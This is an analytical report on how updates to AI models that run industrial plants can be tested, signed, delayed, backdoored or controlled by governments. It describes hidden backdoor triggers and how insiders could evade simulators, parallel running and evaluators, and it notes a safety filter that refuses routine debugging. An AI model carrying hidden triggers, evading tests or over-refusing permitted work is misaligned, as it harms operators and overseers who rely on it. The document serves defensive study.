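Turning a published repair into a working attack used to take scarce expertise. In 2026, Anthropic tested whether its models could do it, using recent security repairs to the Firefox browser and the core of Windows for flaws that had become public after the models' training data ended. The strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, built eight working attacks from 18 Firefox repairs without help. Working without the source code, it also built eight attacks from 21 Windows repairs, each of which gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

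Mythos also worked quickly. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that the model first made Windows crash through one of the flaws after 31 minutes, and that the slowest of the eight complete attacks took about 5.7 hours. SecurityWeek puts the limit at 18 hours. Both figures are much shorter than the normal wait for a repair. Anthropic estimates that a Windows repair typically takes seven days to reach 90 percent of an organization's machines, which often do not have to restart until day 11.

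This was a laboratory test by a company with a commercial interest in its model looking powerful, and an attacker would still need a way to reach the target. Real attacks also start much earlier than they used to, but AI does not clearly explain the change. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the average time from the release of a repair to the first attack as 63 days in 2018 and minus 1 day in 2024. For 2025, *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates minus 7 days, meaning that attacks began on average a week before the repair was released. Much of this reflects skilled groups finding flaws on their own. Kutscher, who heads the consulting arm of the security firm Mandiant, does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI.

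When attacks begin before the repair is out, a plant that waits to install it stays exposed to a flaw that attackers already know how to use. American policy has moved in the direction the formula suggests. In June 2026, CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to repair high-risk flaws quickly and let low-risk ones wait. The deadlines range from three to 60 days, according to Nextgov's *CISA directive revamps how agencies prioritize vulnerable systems* (2026), depending on factors such as whether attackers can reach the flaw from outside and whether they already use it. CISA gave AI's help to attackers as a reason for the change.

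Very few flaws seem to need the shortest deadline. The email company Paubox reports that in CISA's analysis of one large agency, 1 percent of flaws fell in the three-day group and 60 percent could wait for the next system upgrade. Paubox also reports that organizations took a median of 43 days to fully fix a flaw that attackers were known to be using. Most organizations therefore already wait, unintentionally, far longer than any cooldown would require.

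Plants are probably slower still. Cyolo's *When AI Cyber Threats Evolve Faster Than Critical Infrastructure Can Adapt* (2026), marketing material from a company that sells access controls for industrial sites, lists what even a routine repair may require: compatibility tests, the vendor's approval, a safety review and a planned stop. A plant that stops for maintenance twice a year would leave a new flaw open for three months on average, which at $1,000 a day comes to about $90,000. The plant can reduce that cost by making the flaw harder to reach, for example by closing the network connection to it. This lowers *A* in the formula, so a longer wait costs less.

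### If everyone waits

One plant's cooldown works partly because other plants install first. In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* (2026), Paterson objects that programmers who wait are using everyone else as unpaid testers. He thinks the practice cannot last if a whole community adopts it. If all 400 plants waited five days, a fault that shows only in operation would appear at all of them on the sixth day.

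According to Brockmeier, Woodruff replied that programmers who wait rely mainly on security companies, which earn money by finding malicious packages quickly and can do so without any victims. He also thinks some people will always want the newest version. This is a good answer for packages, because a scanner can read their code on the first day, but it is weaker for an operator model, whose weights nobody can read that way. Plants would depend more on one another's experience, so they would lose more if everyone waited.

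In the worked example, this would increase *h*. If bad releases were discovered ten times more slowly, with half still undetected after ten days, the best delay would grow from five days to about 18, and the expected loss at that delay would rise from $6,600 to about $32,000. Each plant would then have reason to wait even longer, which would slow discovery further.

Paterson proposes instead that each new package wait in a queue at the central registry for a few days, where scanners and volunteers could examine it before anyone else could download it. The Debian operating system does something similar, holding most new packages for 2 to 10 days before they move from its unstable version to its testing version. A queue would also alert a package's real owner to a release they never made. Woodruff agreed that queues would be better but thought programmers would resist losing instant distribution.

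Somebody still has to run the model in a real plant first, and the 400 owners could take turns. With a release every month and four plants in the first stage, each plant would go first about once every eight years. If a release proved bad, the other owners could pay for the losses of the plants that went first. This would be fairer than relying on whichever owners had forgotten to set a delay.

### Pinning a version

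An owner who wants to refuse a change altogether can use *version pinning*, which keeps a system on one fixed version until its user chooses to change it. A cooldown only delays updates, so a plant with a seven-day cooldown will still get the refusal to make the compound a week after everyone else, whereas a pinned plant will not get it.

Pinning software to a fixed version blocks updates only to the pinned component. CrowdStrike's customers could pin the sensor program, but they still received new content files. Similarly, if a plant pinned a model's weights, the developer could still change the model's instructions or safety filter.

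A plant that stays on an old version also needs that version to remain available. With a hosted model this is up to the supplier, which has to keep the old weights loaded on expensive computers for a shrinking number of customers. Language model suppliers don't do this for long. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and retired it in October 2025, with a little over two months' notice. A chemical plant may run for 30 years. If every model lasted 16 months, the plant would go through more than twenty of them, and its owner would have little choice about when each change happened. Pinning a hosted model is therefore mostly another form of waiting, unless the contract guarantees the old version for much longer.

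An on-premises copy has no such deadline, as long as the plant can find computers to run it, but the supplier will eventually stop fixing it. Vishal Agarwal, a technology executive quoted by the security company ReversingLabs, sees a "structural conflict" between installing patches quickly and pinning software strictly to fixed versions.

Pinning a model can become expensive, based on the earlier figures. Suppose the developer issues a release at the end of every month for a year, and each repairs one ordinary flaw. A plant that installs each release at once has an expected loss of $600,000 over the year, and one that waits five days each time has an expected loss of about $79,000. A plant that refuses all twelve leaves the first flaw open for 11 months, the second for 10 and so on, for a total of 66 months. At $1,000 a day, that is nearly $2 million. This estimate is probably too high, since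 an attacker who has broken in through one flaw gains little from the next, and a well-isolated plant faces less risk from all of them. Still, an owner who pins the model to keep making one profitable product may be taking on more risk than the product is worth.

Legislators who had put a limit on the compound into the shared model would also object to pinning, because if 5 percent of owners kept the old version, 20 plants could go on making the compound, perhaps at a higher price now that the other 380 had stopped. But if someone captured the channel and removed the limit, the plants that had pinned the restricted version would still not make it.

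### What EU law requires of suppliers

Much of the harm from refusing an update arises because developers bundle security repairs with changes to the model's behaviour. If the developer supplied the repairs separately, a plant could install them and keep the behaviour of its old model. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of products that contain software, requires something close to this separation. Its main duties apply from December 11, 2027.

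Under the Act, a manufacturer must repair security flaws during a *support period*, which must reflect how long people can reasonably expect to use the product. The minimum is five years, unless the product will be in use for less. The preamble lists industrial control systems among products that often stay in use much longer, so a supplier of plant equipment would have trouble justifying only five years. Each security update must remain available for at least ten years after its release, or until the support period ends if that is later. A supplier that sold an on-premises operator model and stopped supporting it after 16 months would probably break these rules.

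The Act also requires manufacturers to provide security updates separately from new functions "where technically feasible". This is usually possible for ordinary software around the model, such as the program that loads the weights, but much harder for flaws in the model itself. Suppose someone discovers that a certain phrase in a purchase order makes the model ignore its pressure targets. The developer could block the phrase with a separate filter. But if it fixes the problem by fine-tuning, the training may also change how the model handles other orders, and there may be no way to deliver the repair without these side effects. A refusal to make a groundwater pollutant is not a security repair in the Act's sense, because it does not close a weakness that an attacker could exploit. But a developer that put such a refusal and a security repair into one set of weights could argue that separating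 them was not feasible.

Where appropriate, products must install security updates automatically by default and let users easily opt out or postpone. The preamble makes an exception for industrial settings where an automatic update could interfere with operations, so European plants should generally be able to keep control of the timing.

Two further provisions limit how much the Act would help an owner who wants to decline an update. The Act covers products and the remote services they need to work, so a hosted model that a plant buys purely as an online service may fall outside it. The Act also lets a manufacturer that has released a substantially modified version of its software repair only the newest version, provided that users of older versions can switch for free and without paying extra to adapt their systems. The developer of the operator model could thus stop repairing the old version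 after a year or two and offer the 400 plants a free move to the current one, which includes the refusal.

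## What a plant can verify in a model update

Before installing a new model, a plant owner will want to know whether the file came from the supplier, whether the supplier made the model as claimed, and whether it will behave as promised. The owner can use cryptography to verify where the file came from. Records of how the supplier made the model are only as reliable as whoever keeps them. To predict how the model will behave, the owner must rely mainly on testing, which is least informative about rare events, and the dangerous events in a chemical plant are rare.

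### Where the file came from

The most developed scheme for signing models comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works. The signing program computes a *hash* of each file, a short number that in practice always changes if anyone alters the file. It lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest with the supplier's secret key. One signature can therefore cover the weights, settings and other files the model loads. If the developer of the 400-plant fleet included the operator model's instructions in the bundle, an intruder could no longer send genuine weights with altered instructions.

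NVIDIA signs each version of its models this way. But on OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), the project's leader, Mihai Maruseac, describes automatic checking by the programs that load models as something for the future. Until then, plant staff have to run the check themselves, because a signature offers no protection unless someone checks it, as the eScan case showed.

A valid signature also doesn't show that a file is current. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, tested a small offline computer that uses a language model to answer questions from stored documents and receives updates as signed packs of documents. Checking only the signature and hashes let through six of nine simulated attacks. A fuller check, which also covered the version, expiry date, revocation and compatibility, stopped those six. Without such a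 check, an attacker who cannot forge a signature could send a plant an old signed model with a known flaw. But a plant may need to go back to an old version after a bad release, so somebody there must be able to authorize an exception.

With a hosted model, the plant never receives a file to check. The supplier could sign each answer together with the version that produced it, but no production system does this, according to Sharif's draft proposal for an internet standard for such signatures. The plant would have to notice a change from the model's behaviour. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) cites a benchmark on which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84 to 51 percent in three months, and users had no way to go back to the earlier version.

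### How the supplier made it

Google (2023) conceded that a signature "cannot answer every question" users have about a model, and proposed adding *provenance*, a record of how a file was made. It consists of *attestations*, signed statements about single steps, for example that one model is a compressed copy of another or that a model reached a certain score on a test. OpenSSF plans to put all of a model's attestations into one file in the next version of its format.

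These records would be most useful after a break-in. If an intruder had altered some of the training data, the developer could look up every model trained on it, and the plants would know which older versions were safe to go back to.

Attestations are less useful for catching the intruder in the first place. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that they only move the point that everyone has to trust. Someone who controls the training computers, or the system that signs the records, can produce a valid record for a tampered model, much as SolarWinds signed tampered builds. Insiders often have this kind of access already. Maruseac mentions interns who sabotaged other interns' work by corrupting a saved copy of a half-trained model, and training then restarted from that copy.

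An outsider also cannot catch such tampering by repeating the training and comparing hashes, because rounding differences give even two runs without tampering different weights. The chips add numbers in varying order, which changes the rounding. If a computer keeps three digits, 100 plus 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101.

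Cesarano and Monperrus suggest splitting the process. Preparing the data, converting files and compressing the weights can give the same result every time, so an outsider can repeat these steps and compare hashes. Only the training would then depend on attestation. This would help the plants considerably, because an outsider could find out if a developer swapped the model during compression, after its safety tests. Researchers are also working on chips that attest to what they ran, and on statistical checks of whether a repeated run ends close enough to the original. Neither yet works at the scale of the largest training runs.

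### Why comparing weights cannot replace code review

A reviewer of an ordinary program can read the changed lines, and a new rule against the compound would probably contain its name. Changed weights aren't readable in this way, partly because a single weight usually contributes to many behaviours.

The size of the difference is also a poor guide to how much the model's behavior has changed. A neural network consists of layers of small units, and swapping two units in a layer along with all their connections changes many of the weights but none of the model's answers. But a slight shift spread over many weights can reverse the model's answer to one kind of order. Maruseac says that users discover whether a model is malicious only when they run it.

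### What clean tests show

Suppose a new version has an unknown probability *p* of doing something forbidden in each test, and that the tests are independent. The probability of *n* clean tests in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper bound on *p* is the value at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. After 3,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.1 percent. If the true failure rate were higher, a model would have less than a 5 percent chance of passing them all.

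Even a perfect test result offers limited reassurance because the operator model makes so many decisions. If it issues set points every five minutes, it makes 288 decisions a day at each plant and 115,200 across the fleet. The table shows how many forbidden actions could still be consistent with that result.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the rate | Forbidden actions in the fleet at that rate |
|---|---|---|
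| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1,152 a day |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 115 a day |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 a day |
| 126 million | 1 in 42 million | 1 a year |

The bound applies only to situations like the ones tested. Suppose the cooling fails while the reactor is hot about once a year at each plant, and the new version would respond wrongly every time. If the developer draws 3,000 test situations at random from a year of ordinary operation, there is a 97 percent chance that none of them is a cooling failure. The model would then pass every test and make about 400 dangerous mistakes across all the plants in its first year. If the safety systems fail 1 time in 200, as in the earlier example, they would fail to stop about two of these mistakes.

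The developer can learn much more from the same number of tests by choosing the situations. If it simulates 3,000 different cooling failures and the model handles them all correctly, the bound for cooling failures is 0.1 percent, or 0.4 mistakes a year in the whole fleet. With random tests, the developer would need more than 300 million clean results to show as much. But this works only for dangers somebody has thought of, and only if the 3,000 cases really differ. If they are slight variations on 30 cases, they may show little more than 30 tests would, for which the bound is 10 percent. The developer also has to start the count again with each release, because results for the old weights don't carry over to the new ones.

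### Behaviour that waits for a trigger

Random tests are almost useless for finding hidden behaviour that appears only under conditions someone chose, such as an order containing the secret reference number in the earlier example. If the number has 12 digits, a million test orders with random numbers have a one in a million chance of including it.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that better testing cannot always solve the problem. They studied classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, for example by marking loan applications as approved or rejected. They showed that any classifier can be given a backdoor that testers cannot detect if they can only send inputs and look at the answers, because finding even one input on which the altered version differs from the original would take an infeasible amount of computing.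 The proof assumes that nobody can forge digital signatures, which plants already assume whenever they check the signature on an update.

Goldwasser and colleagues' other main result is that a backdoor can be undetectable even to testers who have all the weights and the training data. This is more worrying but narrower, since they proved it only for two simple kinds of network, assuming that certain mathematical problems are as hard as researchers believe. They left open whether it extends to other popular training methods, so it does not show that backdoors in today's language models are undetectable. It does show a gap in provenance records, because the supplier in this proof follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and misuses only the random numbers that training needs. An outsider would have to supply or check those numbers too.

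*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a partial answer. It covers hidden behaviour that a model learned only from the labels on its training examples. A defender with the model's weights can reconstruct the trigger condition from as many labelled examples as the attacker used, because a training method that can teach the condition to the model can also teach it to the defender's model. An attacker cannot avoid this by choosing a condition that is too hard to learn, because the attacked model could not learn it either. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with the theory.

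However, the defender needs examples of the trigger and may have none until something has gone wrong. If investigators used production records to find which orders had yielded the compound, they might be able to work out what those orders had in common. Kaneko's result does not cover insiders who can change the weights directly or control the randomness in training, and some of the developer's staff could probably do both.

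### The state of detection

The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, began a programme on this problem in 2020. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main ways to find a backdoor in a finished model. One looks for statistical oddities in the weights, which is quick but much less effective on large models. The other searches backwards for an input that triggers the hidden behaviour, which was arguably more successful but needs much more computing. Methods that worked on images often failed on language, so a model that reads sensor data might need its own methods.

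Reese and colleagues consider large language models an unsolved problem, partly because the models accept far too many inputs to search. Nobody can yet be sure of removing a backdoor completely without damaging the model. Reese and colleagues also found that models pick up exploitable shortcuts without any attacker, for example by associating cows with grass. An investigator who finds a plant's model behaving dangerously in one odd situation may therefore be unable to tell sabotage from a training flaw.

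Two newer methods do not require the tester to know the trigger. The scanner in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) uses the tendency of backdoored models to repeat fragments of the training examples that taught them the hidden behaviour. Microsoft also found that part of a trigger, or a garbled version of it, often works as well as the whole, which gives the tester more chances to hit it. Microsoft reports few false alarms in tests on models with up to 14 billion weights. But the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. It might miss a hidden instruction to make the compound, because the set points would vary with the state of the plant.

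In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) take a second model that they assume to be clean and train it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts to imitate the suspect model's internal activity. Because these prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger for a hidden behaviour, the clean model learns only the suspect's normal behaviour. They then run both models on 518 groups of other prompts and rank the groups by how much the two models differ.

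One of Haselhorst and colleagues' test models reacted to people who expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter also stood out clearly, which would have given a strong hint to a tester who knew nothing about the trigger. The method gave a signal for all eight models with backdoors. When the researchers trained the Harry Potter model to avoid detection, its backdoor became unreliable, but they tried this with only one backdoor.

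A plant might be able to use its old operator model as the clean model. But a reference number used as a trigger has no related topics that would reveal it, and Haselhorst and colleagues do not expect their method to find arbitrary triggers from ordinary prompts. They tested only models with 7 to 9 billion weights and warn that a clean result does not prove that a model has no backdoor. In one of their backdoored models, they found only weak signs of the memorized examples that Microsoft's scanner looks for.

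Researchers can learn more from a model's internals once they know the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a fixed sequence of words. Some internal features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but these were not always the features that caused the switch. A developer who knows the trigger might therefore turn off the part of a model that recognizes it without stopping the behaviour.

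All these methods except plain testing require the model's weights. A plant that uses a hosted model does not have them, and a supplier may be reluctant to give them to 400 customers.

### Precautions that do not depend on detection

A plant can reduce the damage from a bad update without knowing what is wrong with it. A simulator is usually the cheapest place to start, and the model can cause a thousand cooling failures there without hurting anyone. The simulated plant responds to the model's commands, so the test also shows errors that build up. An accurate simulator is therefore good protection against accidents. But engineers fit simulators largely to data from normal operation, so simulators are likely to be least accurate in emergencies, where the tests matter most. An insider who sabotages the model can evade the test by using a trigger that the simulation doesn't contain. Simulated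 readings may also be cleaner than real ones, so the insider could set hidden behaviour to appear only when the readings look real.

*Parallel running* tests the new version at the real plant. The new version receives the same orders and sensor readings as the old one and calculates its own set points, but only the old version's commands reach the equipment. Engineers then review the decisions on which the two versions differ. If they differ on 1 percent of decisions, each plant has about three cases a day, few enough for a person to examine. An owner would probably discover the refusal to make the compound, because the new version would turn down an order that the old one accepted.

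A month of parallel running gives a single plant only an 8 percent chance of seeing a cooling failure that happens once a year. All 400 plants together would see about 33, so they would learn much more by sharing their results. But parallel running still misses mistakes that develop over time. If the new version repeatedly outputs a slightly higher temperature setting, the reactor stays at the temperature the old version set, and nobody sees what the extra heat would have done. Parallel running and simulation therefore work best together.

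Parallel running helps against an insider only if the trigger arrives during the trial. The plant can improve its chances by keeping the old version running, without control, after the handover. If an order with the secret reference number arrives a year later, the old version will refuse it, the new one will accept it, and the log will record the disagreement. This fails if the old version has the same hidden behaviour. It also becomes less useful as the two versions disagree more often for legitimate reasons and staff stop reading the log.

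Most plants could not afford to test every release thoroughly, but they could share an evaluator. If an evaluation cost a hypothetical $2 million, each of the 400 plants would pay $5,000. Reese and colleagues recommend a dedicated testing team or certification body for AI in critical systems. An outside evaluator is likely to catch some accidental flaws because it will think of tests that the developer did not. OpenAI, for example, had no test for flattery. The evaluator could also examine the weights under a confidentiality agreement and sign the hash of the version it approved, so that each plant could check that it had received that version. An insider at the developer would have to get past tests that the developer has never seen, which is harder than getting past its own. But given the current limits of detection, a careful insider might still succeed, or might bribe someone at the evaluator.

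A plant can limit what any version of the model may command without first finding the fault in it. A short ordinary program between the model and the control system could reject any reactor temperature above 95 degrees, any change faster than two degrees a minute and any recipe that is not on an approved list. Engineers can review this program line by line, and it rarely needs to change. It works the same way whether a bad command comes from a training error or a secret trigger. The program could also withhold an order's reference number and pass the model only the product, quantity and delivery date. It could round the quantity in case somebody hid a trigger in its last digits.

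Rules like these work better against accidents than against someone who knows them. In Feretzakis and Papaspyridis's experiment, a simple check that rejected malformed answers cut the error rate among the smallest model's answers from 81 to 46 percent, with no observed loss of correct ones. They then gave the system a pack of false documents with a valid signature, and it answered none of the 30 questions correctly that it had got right before. It gave the planted answer to 14 of them, and 13 of those answers passed further checks because the checks compared them with the same false documents.

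An insider at the developer would likewise look for harm that the rules permit. The model could ruin batches without exceeding 95 degrees, or make the compound by combining two approved recipes. It could not command a temperature of 120 degrees, no matter how well someone hid the instruction, unless the developer could also rewrite the checking program. If the model and the program arrive through the same update channel, one release can change both.

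## Who can direct the company that holds the channel

Even a plant that checks every update depends on what the developer decides to send or withhold, and the developer may not be free to decide. The government of the country where it is based can give it orders, and its owners, executives and large customers can put pressure on it. Events in 2026 showed how quickly such pressure can affect the users of an AI model, although none of those users were chemical plants.

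### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organizations that defend computer systems.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could access either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement also covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane.

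Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes this as recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". An American company with only American staff, which the order did not cover, also lost access. Anthropic's other models kept running.

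Commerce and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. Commerce feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and got it to point out flaws in software. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models found the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same code. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a commercial reason to play down the problem. The law firm Mayer Brown, which is critical of the order's legal basis, still thinks public reports of the models' offensive abilities gave the government's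 concern some foundation (*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026).

On June 26, Commerce let a list of trusted partners, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew all the controls on June 30, and Fable came back the next day.

In the meantime, Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new safety filter for Fable that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases and passes the blocked requests to an older model. Anthropic concedes that the filter also stops harmless programming work more often. The company also committed to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, tell it quickly about ways around those safeguards, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work toward a common industry standard. In its letter of June 26, Commerce had already noted a promise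 to cooperate on "protocols and standards and releases", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. DW, citing the later letter, reports that Commerce lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them.

Commerce claimed the power to stop access, and a company whose best product is switched off has a strong reason to offer changes. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Commerce also had the power to order a new filter. Fable now refuses some routine debugging, even for a programmer in Brazil, because of a negotiation in Washington. A government could use the same method to get a compound refused at all 400 plants in the running example without passing a law about it.

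### Was access to the model an export?

The order's legal basis was uncertain. Export law traditionally covers goods, software and technical information that leave the country or reach a foreigner, but a person using a hosted model receives only its answers. Mayer Brown cites three Commerce opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought Commerce lacked it.

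*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, reaches a similar conclusion, because a "release" of technology under the existing rules must reveal the technology, and a Fable user never sees the weights. Commerce might reply that a foreign laboratory can train its own model on millions of Fable's answers. The essay considers this reply weak, because the rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States don't cover a program's machine-readable form, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein (2026), writing three days after the order in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the authority for it plausible but the facts unclear.

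Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, asked a federal court on June 23 to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). By then the models had been off for eleven days. The head of the bureau responsible later told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the order beforehand and that the law did not require such a review (S&P Global, 2026). Judges and legislators can undo an order like this or deter the next one, but they rarely act within 90 minutes.

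Commerce used a type of order that lets it notify a company confidentially. The public learned of this one at once because Anthropic had to explain why its product had vanished. If the order had led only to a slightly stricter filter, perhaps nobody outside the company would have noticed.

If the 400 plants had used a hosted operator model, the same order would have shut it down at every plant on a Friday evening, with batches still in the reactors. The local controllers would have held their last set points while staff worked out what to do. The outage would have lasted 18 days, or 7,200 plant-days across the fleet, and any plant whose staff could no longer run a batch by hand would have produced nothing during that time.

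On-premises copies would have kept running. A government has a better legal claim to block a new version for a foreign plant that keeps its own copy than for one that uses the model over the internet, because sending weights abroad is much closer to an ordinary export than answering a question online. But the plant with its own copy can keep using the old version.

### The Pentagon's fear of its own supplier

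Earlier in 2026, another part of the US government had worried about the opposite problem, that Anthropic had power over its customer, the Department of Defense (which the administration calls the Department of War).

The facts here come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The department had used special versions of Claude since March 2025. Its contracts prohibited using them for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic could not technically enforce these limits or see how the department used the model. In the fall of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on these two uses. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to fight autonomously, and that existing law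 did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible.

The department held that the military, under elected leaders, decides how to use its equipment within the law, and that no supplier should have a veto. This principle is reasonable whatever one thinks of the two restrictions, because a commander who discovers during a battle that a tool won't do something may have no time to find another.

On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law on essential supplies, to compel it. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, though some had up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and barred military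 contractors from doing any business with the company.

As the lawsuit went on, the government's technical case shifted from the running model to its updates. On March 2, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations. In a declaration on March 17, he called it "reasonably likely" that the company's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off. Anthropic replied that it could not reach a model once it was running on the department's systems. The model stays as it is until someone replaces it with a newly trained one, and the department and its cloud companies test each replacement before approving it. In his next declaration, a week later, Michael dropped the shutdown claim and discussed only updates. By the summer, the government argued that Anthropic might send it a "poisoned" new version.

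The government never rebutted Anthropic's evidence that the company had no access. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can read. The California district court noted that many of the military's software suppliers could slip unwanted functions into an update. According to the government, a loss of trust set Anthropic apart.

The fear of a poisoned update was better founded than the fear of a remote switch-off. The government did not explain why its own tests would miss a poisoned update, but research on hidden triggers suggests that they could. That risk applies to every company that sells language models to the military, though, and the government offered very little evidence that Anthropic was likely to send such an update. Michael's main example was a question that an unnamed Anthropic executive had asked about one military operation.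 Anthropic took no further action and told the department that it did not object.

In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts because a safeguard meant for the general public also blocked work by experts. Nobody at the CDC appears to have thought the refusals were deliberate or even careless. Anthropic and its partners then adjusted the service.

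### Two courts, two laws

On August 27, the district court ruled mostly for Anthropic. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for publicly criticizing it and had denied the company a chance to respond. She also found that the law Hegseth relied on concerns covert sabotage by an adversary and does not cover a company openly insisting on contract terms. The department could still buy AI from other companies.

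A month later, on September 25, the appeals court for the District of Columbia upheld the department's separate exclusion of Anthropic under a second law, by two votes to one. That law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the court reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the supplier's motive does not matter. The majority had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But it held that the department could reasonably fear a future version of Claude that would not perform tasks the department considered necessary and permitted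 by contract.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

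The rulings are compatible because the two laws use different words. But the appeals court's reading could penalize a developer for building a restraint into a model. Suppose a few of the 400 plants worked for the military, and the developer publicly announced that its next version would refuse to make the groundwater pollutant. Under this reading, training the model to refuse would count as manipulating the product, however openly the developer did it, and the department might exclude the developer from its supply chain. The law covers only government purchasing, so it would not directly affect the other plants. Still, a developer with a large military customer would hesitate to add such a limit.

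### Compelled updates

Commerce told Anthropic to withhold something. A company would have to do much more to comply with an order to build, sign and send something new, and the best-known attempt to compel this ended without a decision.

In December 2015, two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered one attacker's work iPhone but did not know the passcode, and the phone might erase its data after ten wrong guesses. On February 16, 2016, a federal magistrate ordered Apple to provide a special version of the phone's software that would not erase the data, would add no delays between guesses, and would let a computer enter the guesses. The FBI could not use its own version because an iPhone runs only system software signed by Apple.

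The government relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their decisions. It pointed out that it had a warrant, that the county that owned the phone had consented, and that Apple could lock the software to this one phone and keep it on its own premises. Apple answered that Congress had never given courts such a power and that forcing it to write code violated its freedom of speech. It estimated that the job would take six to ten employees two to four weeks, and it expected many more requests once the software existed.

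In a separate case in Brooklyn, another magistrate refused to make Apple unlock a phone. The San Bernardino dispute then ended in March, when the FBI got into the phone with an outside party's help and withdrew its request. No higher court decided whether the government can make a company sign software it doesn't want to release. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act raised a similar question in 2026, but he chose the designation instead.

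A government could similarly ask the developer of the operator model to make a version for one plant that secretly reports who orders a certain chemical. The developer could fine-tune it in a few days, lock it to that plant and send it with a genuine signature. A police investigation into a nerve agent might well justify this. But Apple's worry about later requests applies here too, because building the first version is most of the work, and adapting it for a second plant would take little more.

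If the government had a copy of the signing key, it would not need to ask the company, so no one there would have a chance to object. In the Apple case, the company's engineers, lawyers and chief executive all had that chance, and they took the argument to the public.

### When the supplier is abroad

The government of the country where a plant operates may have no authority over the company that updates the plant's AI model. Public transport in Norway is a real example.

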